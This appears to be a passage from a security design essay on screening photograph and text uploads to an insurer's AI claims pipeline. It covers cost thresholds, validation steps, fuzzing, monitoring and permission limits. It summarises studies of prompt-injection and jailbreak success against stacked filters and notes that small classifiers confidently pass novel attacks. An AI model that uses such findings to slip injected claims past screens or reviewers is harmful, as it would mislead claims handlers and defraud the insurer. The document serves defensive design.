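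*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where responding to every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector worthless. The study analyses policies of waiting before responding. An insurer can often wait, because it rarely pays a claim within minutes and a second suspicious request on the same insurance policy may arrive in the meantime.

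The choice between responses comes down to an expected cost. Let p be the chance that a flagged request is an attack and L the loss if the attack succeeds. For each response, let a be the cost of handling the request, h the harm to an honest customer, and s the share of attacks that succeed anyway. Then

expected cost = a + (1 − p)h + psL.

The figures below are invented, and L is £4,000. Under "reduced permissions", the service withholds the damage grade and drafted summary, so the claims handler works from the original photograph and text.

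| Response | Handling (a) | Harm to an honest customer (h) | Attacks that still succeed (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept as usual | £0 | £0 | 100% |
| Reduced permissions | £0.50 | £0 | 50% |
| Review by a person | £1 | £1 | 20% |
| Request for another photograph | £1 | £4 | 15% |
| Rejection | £0 | £500 | 5% |

Rejection leaves 5% because some attackers will try again and get through. The expected cost per request then depends on how likely an attack is:

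| Chance of an attack (p) | Accept | Reduced permissions | Review | Another photograph | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (average request) | £0.40 | £0.70 | £2.08 | £5.06 | £500 |
| 0.05% | £2.00 | £1.50 | £2.40 | £5.30 | £500 |
| 0.47% (first check alone) | £18.80 | £9.90 | £5.76 | £7.80 | £499 |
| 8.7% (0.1% false positives) | £348 | £175 | £72 | £57 | £474 |
| 30% (two checks) | £1,200 | £601 | £242 | £184 | £410 |
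| 95% (for example, an exact match) | £3,800 | £1,901 | £761 | £571 | £215 |

Each response is the cheapest over some range of attack probabilities. With these figures, the service should accept a request when the chance of an attack is below 0.025%, reduce permissions up to about 0.125%, use a reviewer up to about 1.5%, ask for another photograph up to about 55%, and reject the request above that. When two checks agree, the chance of an attack is 30%, so the service should ask for another photograph rather than reject the request.

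The result depends on the assumption that reviewers stop 80% of the attacks they see. Reviewers who open 200 harmless claims for every attack may read less closely. If they stop only 40% of attacks, a review at p = 0.47% costs about £13, more than either asking for another photograph or reducing permissions. Ignored alarms therefore make the detector less useful and change which response is best. The company can measure how closely reviewers read by adding a few known attacks to the queue and counting how many they find.

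The threshold depends just as much on the size of the loss. If L is £4 million instead of £4,000 and everything else is unchanged, rejection becomes the cheapest response once p passes about 0.12%. Anthropic applied roughly this reasoning to biology, accepting many false positives because, it argued, misuse could be catastrophic. It softened the effect by passing blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, and OpenAI does something similar with suspected hacking requests. Both are forms of reduced permissions, and they work well where the weaker model can still answer most harmless questions.

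Precision is an average over all requests above the threshold, and those that barely cross it are less likely to be attacks than those with the highest scores. Suppose the detector catches 70 attacks at a strict threshold with a 0.1% false-positive rate, and another 25 when the threshold is lowered to give a 2% rate. About 1,070 requests score above the strict threshold, and 6.5% of them are attacks. About 19,000 fall between the two thresholds, and 0.13% of them are attacks. The insurer should ask for another photograph when a request scores above the strict threshold. For requests between the two, a review and reduced permissions each cost about £3 per request, but reduced permissions take half the staff time.

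A threshold with a low average cost can still be unfair. If half of the requests for another photograph go to the 5% of customers who write in a second language, the table still puts the inconvenience at £4 per request, as it would if the requests were spread evenly. The insurer should therefore set a ceiling on any group's false-positive rate and reject any threshold that breaks it before comparing costs. Each group should also get a response it can use. Sending another photograph doesn't help a customer whose wording set off the text detector, but a claims handler who reads the original text can clear the claim in two minutes.

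## Assembling and running the pipeline

The claims service needs nine steps to turn the five layers into a working pipeline, because receiving the file, running the models and choosing a response also need limits. The figures in this design are illustrative, and a real insurer would replace them with measurements from its own traffic.

| Step | Input | Limit | Time allowance | Decision | Log entry |
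|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive | Bytes from any route | 20 MB per photograph | 60 s | Stop reading and reject | Route, byte count, hash |
| 2. Check the schema | Form fields, image header | Permitted values; 50 million pixels | 20 ms | Reject and name the rule | Rule, schema version |
| 3. Decode | The original file, in an isolated process | 500 MB of memory | 5 s | Reject if the decoder fails | Decoder version, dimensions, reason for exit |
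| 4. Convert | Pixels and text | 4,000 characters and 2,000 tokens after conversion | 0.5 s | Continue with the converted copies, or reject | Code version, number of characters removed |
| 5. Examine metadata | Original file, form, decoded picture | Permitted fields only | 2 s | Continue and record findings | Each mismatch, with its values |
| 6. Compare | Hashes, fingerprints, comparison text | 48 hours of recent queries | 0.2 s | Reject an exact match, hold a near one | Signature number, library version |
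| 7. Score | Form and text | One threshold per detector | 0.3 s | Continue and record scores | Scores, threshold version |
| 8. Run the models | Reduced pictures, cleaned text | 500-token summary; no tools | 20 s | Withhold the results until step 9 | Model versions, grade, share of neurons out of range |
| 9. Choose a response | All findings and scores | Estimated chance of an attack | 10 ms | Accept, reduce permissions, review, ask for another photograph or reject | Response and reasons |

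The allowances after the upload add up to about 28 seconds, though an ordinary request might take only three. The customer waits only for steps 1 to 4, which take at most about 5.5 seconds once the upload has finished. The app then confirms that the claim has arrived, and the remaining steps run in the background. The customer receives any later decision in a message some hours afterwards, and this delay also keeps attackers from getting quick feedback.

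Each log entry has a random request number. The log contains no photographs, descriptions or coordinates, so the engineers who monitor the service can read it without seeing customers' claims.

### Three requests

A driver sends a 3 MB photograph of a dented door. The header gives the image's size as 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and the decoder returns 36 MB of pixel data in a fifth of a second. The conversion step makes a 224 by 224 copy for the classifier and a larger one for the language model. The metadata agree with the form, no signature matches, and about 2% of the classifier's neurons have activations outside their normal ranges, as expected for an ordinary picture. The service accepts the request, and the claims handler sees the full photograph, the reduced copies, a grade of "dented" and a short summary.

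A second customer uploads a 35 MB photograph through the website. The server stops reading after 20 MB plus one byte and replies that the limit is 20 MB and that the app can shrink the picture. It does not store or decode the file. The 300 kB decompression bomb described earlier would pass step 1 and fail step 2.

The third request is legitimate but looks suspicious. It is the earlier torchlight photograph of a flooded car in a tree, sent through a messaging app. The capture date is wrong, the compression tables don't match the stated phone, and the anomaly score is in the top 1%. Suppose metadata this odd is three times as common in attacks as in legitimate requests, and a score this high is 20 times as common. If the two signs are independent, they raise the chance of an attack from 0.01% to about 0.6%. If they share a cause, such as the messaging app's compression, the chance may be closer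 to 0.2%. Under the costs worked out earlier, human review is the cheapest response in either case. A claims handler opens the original, recognises the flood and clears the claim in two minutes. The photograph is then added to the harmless test set, which probably had few night pictures.

### Failed checks and error messages

Checks can crash or time out, so someone has to decide beforehand whether to let a request through when that happens. *HydroJEV* (2026), a system that screens data from water networks for cyber-attacks and faults, uses a fast screen that may clear a reading as harmless. When the screen itself fails, the system always sends the reading to a slower reviewer.

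The claims service can't follow that rule during a long outage. It receives about 42,000 requests an hour, so if the perplexity model failed for an hour, having a person review every unscored request would take about 1,400 hours. Admitting them all would let about four attacks skip the check. That might be tolerable during an outage, but always admitting unscored requests would be dangerous, because an attacker could bypass the check every time by writing a text that makes it time out.

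A better policy treats isolated failures differently from widespread ones. If a single request times out while others pass, the service retries it once in a fresh process and holds it as suspicious if it fails again. If most requests fail together, the likely cause is a fault in the service, so the requests can wait in a queue until the check recovers. After, say, four hours, the service could release them with reduced permissions. This option isn't available for steps 1 to 4, because a request can't safely continue without a decoded picture and a valid form.

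A check that didn't run must also leave a different log entry from a check that passed. For *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to pick their five main problems with models in production. The most common choice, picked by 19, was silent failure, in which a model gives wrong results without warning. Only four chose input validation. The sample is small and came through the researchers' contacts, but the top answer matches how pipelines fail.

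The researchers propose reporting such failures with HTTP status codes, the numbers that web servers return with each reply. A 200 would mean a successful prediction, and a 500 would cover problems such as invalid input or an adversarial attack. Using status codes is sound, but 500 is a poor choice for bad input. HTTP defines codes from 400 to 499 as faults in the request and codes from 500 upwards as faults in the server. Many programs automatically resend a request after a 500, so the service would keep receiving the same malformed file. The operator's count of outages would also include attacks.

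The claims service can return 413 for a file that is too large, 422 for a field that breaks a rule and 503 when it is overloaded. Everything else gets 202, which means the server has accepted the request for processing. Requests that the service will later hold get the same code at the same speed as those it will accept, so an attacker can't tell from the reply whether a detector reacted. The service can reveal exact rules, such as the size limit, because honest customers need to know them and an attacker could find them in a few tries anyway.

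### One entrance and one release number

Every request must pass through the same checks, whichever route it takes into the service. Enforcing this at the model servers is safer than relying on a shared library of checks, which programmers could forget to call. The model servers accept only one internal format, which contains pixels, cleaned text and a request number, and network rules let only the pipeline send it. A new route that bypasses the checks therefore fails from the start. Resent requests start again at step 1, because the rules may have changed since the first attempt.

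Nineteen of the 30 practitioners also named model versioning as a main difficulty in building models into software. In a pipeline, the same problem applies to the components around the model. Suppose a team replaces the decoder on Monday but doesn't re-record the classifier's normal neuron ranges until Friday. For four days, the anomaly detector compares neuron values produced with the new decoder against ranges recorded with the old one, and it may flag thousands of legitimate photographs. The classifier may also lose accuracy if nobody has retrained it.

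A single release number should identify one tested combination of schema, decoder, conversion code, signature library, thresholds and models. Each request finishes under the release it started with. New hashes of known attacks are an exception. They need to go live within minutes, so the team can add them as minor versions (42.1, 42.2) without changing anything else.

The team can first run release 43 on 1% of traffic, or 10,000 requests a day. That is enough to reveal a jump in false alarms, but it includes only about one attack, so the team measures detection by replaying stored attacks. If release 43 causes problems, the operator restores all of release 42, unless release 43 included a security patch for the decoder. In that case, the team has to build and test release 42 with the patched decoder, because the original release 42 still has the flaw.

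A new decoder can also change the fingerprints used to compare recent queries. For the first 48 hours, the service could fingerprint every picture with both versions, if the old decoder is still safe to run.

### What combined defences gain and cost

Defences that work alone can weaken each other when combined. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a system to find out how often this happens. They began with 35 published defences. Eleven had no public code, four were for tabular data and six would not run, which left 14 that worked with little or no repair. The team put 11 defences into containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and gave them all the same input and output format.

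Landseer generates every valid sequence of these defences, more than 700, and applies each to a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It then compares each combination with the same combination minus one defence, classing changes of less than 2% as noise and changes of more than 5% as severe.

Earlier researchers had considered 15 pairs of defences, and eight of these conflicted. The stage at which a defence acted made a large difference. Removing outliers from the training data before adversarial training greatly improved both defences, but an outlier defence applied after training conflicted with adversarial training. When certain later defences were present, removing outliers before adding a watermark gave better results than removing them afterwards.

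Sharma and colleagues found that defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations. They count any sizeable change as interference, including an improvement, so the figure overstates the harm. They suggest that later-stage defences, such as input screening, may combine better, but they tested mainly training-time methods on one small model.

Their method is more useful to the insurer than their percentages. The team can run the test set through the full pipeline, then again with each of the five layers removed in turn. This would expose problems that testing each layer separately misses. For example, if somebody adds a smoothing filter to the conversion step, feature squeezing has less to remove later, so its scores for altered photographs may drop even though both defences passed their own tests.

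Running several defences also takes computing time. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured three input defences on 100 clean pictures in a traffic-monitoring system built from several models. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), measured a set of text filters in front of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 language model.

| System | Defence | Requests per second | Change | Average delay |
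|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic pictures | None | 0.662 | – | 37.4 s |
| Traffic pictures | Added noise | 0.648 | −2.1% | 38.7 s |
| Traffic pictures | Smoothing | 0.633 | −4.4% | 38.2 s |
| Traffic pictures | Learned filter | 0.664 | +0.3% | 36.8 s |
| Text | None | 14.1 | – | 0.31 s |
| Text | All filters, plus metrics | 11.7 | −17% | 0.40 s |

The learned filter adds work, so its small speedup must be measurement noise, and the other picture results could be off by a similar amount. The slowdowns look small partly because the traffic models are slow. The system finishes a picture every 1.5 seconds, and each picture spends most of its 37 seconds waiting in a queue, so a few extra milliseconds make little difference.

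The text filters took a larger share. The claims service averages 11.6 requests a second, so one processor like Maloyan's would have 22% to spare without the filters and only 1% with them. (The delays in the table are for prompts of 2,048 tokens. At 8,192 tokens the overhead falls from 28% to about 12%, because the model's own work grows faster than the filters'.)

Maloyan's text pipeline broadly resembles the image pipeline. It standardizes the text, checks its perplexity, looks for injected commands, screens for toxic content, runs the model and checks the answer, stopping at the first failure. It has no decoder to isolate, so it avoids the most dangerous step in the image pipeline. It needs the output check because a language model's answers aren't limited to a short list, as the damage classifier's grades are. The claims service needs this check for its summaries.

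The pipeline in the thesis runs the perplexity filter first, although that filter, at 42 milliseconds, is the slowest Maloyan timed. Pattern matching is far quicker and would be a better first check.

An automated attack on language models that grade other models' answers succeeded 73.8% of the time against the most vulnerable model when it had no protection. The success rate was 58.4% with a perplexity filter, 63.7% with an instruction filter, 67.5% with content moderation and 42.1% with all three together. If the filters had missed attacks independently, the combined rate would have been about 46%, and the difference from the observed rate is within the margin of error. Each filter therefore seems to have contributed to the reduction. A vote among seven different models cut the rate to 19.3%, but it would require seven million model calls a day at the claims service.

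In a separate test based on a 2024 competition with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, three layers of protection cut the attack success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%. No combination of filters stopped every class of attack.

A two-stage screen saves money by sending only a fraction of the traffic to its stronger classifier, which *Exstill* (2026) also describes as its drawback. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a three-stage text screen made up of fixed patterns, a small classifier on a CPU, and a larger model on a GPU. The small classifier settled 80% of familiar prompts, and the screen cost up to five times less than sending everything to the larger model. However, when attacks were of types missing from its training data, the small classifier confidently passed 72% of them as harmless, so they never reached the larger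 model.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't catch those attacks, because the small classifier scored them as safe with high confidence. The service also has to send some of the inputs it accepts to the stronger check. The two stages should use different kinds of checks, since two prompts to the same underlying model tend to fail on the same inputs, as *Agentic Security* (2026) warns.

### Testing before release

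Fuzzing means feeding a program many deliberately damaged inputs. A fuzzer for the claims service starts with valid JPEG and PNG files, then flips bytes, cuts files short and changes the stated lengths. Each block of a PNG file has a checksum, so a decoder that verifies it rejects most random damage immediately. The fuzzer must recalculate the checksum after each change, or it will test little except the checksum code. The pipeline passes the test for a file if it returns a picture within the limits or a clean rejection within five seconds, and then handles the next request normally. The last condition matters because several of the vLLM flaws let one bad request stop the server for everyone.

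A permanent test set should include every file that has caused a crash, every attack that got through, and every legitimate request that a check wrongly blocked. The team runs the whole set through the pipeline before each release. The legitimate requests are easy to forget, but without them a fix for a missed attack can bring back an old false alarm unnoticed.

Adversarial exercises are used to find failures that nobody has stored yet. The attackers should know the whole design, as in the adaptive test protocol described earlier, and have a goal that matters to the insurer. "Get a false engineer's finding onto the claims handler's screen" is a better goal than "evade the perplexity filter" because it lets them bypass the filter. Maloyan treats these exercises as part of a cycle that continues after release.

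A new check should then run on live traffic for a few weeks without blocking anything, while the log records what it would have done. This gives a good estimate of false alarms, including those caused by phones and weather conditions missing from the test set. It is much less useful for estimating detection, because attackers don't react to a check that has no effect. After the trial, the team can let the check hold requests at first, and let it reject them only if its record justifies that.

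### Watching the live service

Reading a random sample of accepted requests by hand finds few missed attacks. If five attacks a day pass among 980,000 accepted requests, a person who reads 1,000 of them a day will see one attack about every six months. An automatic check can cover more requests. A stronger detector run on 20,000 accepted requests a day would process a missed attack about every ten days, and at a 1% false-positive rate it would leave about 200 requests a day for people to read.

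*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, is a good example of how to check a lightweight screen. The researchers ran both the screen and their full classifiers on 5,000 conversations. The screen discarded 78.4% of them, but only a small fraction of those that the full classifiers rated as moderate or severe.

Customers also find faults. In the survey by Abdelkader and colleagues, 19 practitioners relied on user feedback to notice a failing model, and 16 relied on monitoring tools. Every rejection or delay should therefore include a simple way to appeal to a person, who judges the original photograph and text without seeing the anomaly score. Counting appeals will underestimate false alarms, because many customers will just take another picture or give up.

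A sudden change in the rejection rate is the most useful automatic warning. If the schema normally rejects 1,000 requests a day, random variation will usually move the count by no more than about 60, so a count of 1,300 is worth investigating. Storms and weekends cause larger swings, so it helps to compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks and to count rejections separately by route, phone model and release.

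| Sign | Likely cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections jump for one phone model | New camera software | A few of the rejected files |
| Rejections on one route fall to zero | The check no longer runs there | An oversized test file sent by that route |
| The models process more requests than the pipeline passed | A program calls the models directly | Request numbers missing from the log |
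| One customer's requests keep timing out | Inputs built to slow a check | The stored originals |
| Claims handlers correct more damage grades | Drift, a bad release or an attack | Corrections grouped by release |

None of these signs reliably reveals that a detector has stopped catching attacks. If the detector in the earlier example began missing every attack, its 20,093 daily flags would fall by only 95, which is less than the ordinary daily variation. The team can check for this failure by planting known attacks. If it sends 50 a day from test accounts that can't receive money, and the pipeline normally flags 47 or 48, a day with only 35 flagged means something has broken. The planted attacks cover only known methods, so the team still needs the exercises to test for new ones.

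### Limiting the damage

Some hostile inputs will get through the pipeline, so the models behind it have to be hard to fool and unable to do much harm. Adversarial training makes the classifier more robust but less accurate. The lost accuracy probably outweighs the benefit if the classifier's grade only determines the order of the claims handlers' queue, but robustness is more valuable if the grade determines the payment.

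Limiting permissions works even when nobody recognises the attack. In the agent system that Maloyan describes, a table fixed at the start of each session lists the tools the model may use, and instructions injected later cannot add to it. Any code the model writes runs in a container with limits on time, memory and network access. High-risk code also needs a person's approval, and the system blocks it if nobody is available. Across 847 attack scenarios, a set of such protections reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4%. Because some attacks still succeeded, the list of permitted tools should be as short as the task allows, and for the claims summary it can be empty.

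The remaining protection is a person who confirms each payment. If the language model writes the confirmation screen, an injected lie about an engineer's inspection reaches the person who is supposed to catch it. An ordinary program should fill in the screen from the company's own records, including the payee, the amount, the original photograph and whether an engineer's report exists. The claims handler would then see "Engineer's report: none on file" beside the summary's claim that an engineer has confirmed a total loss.
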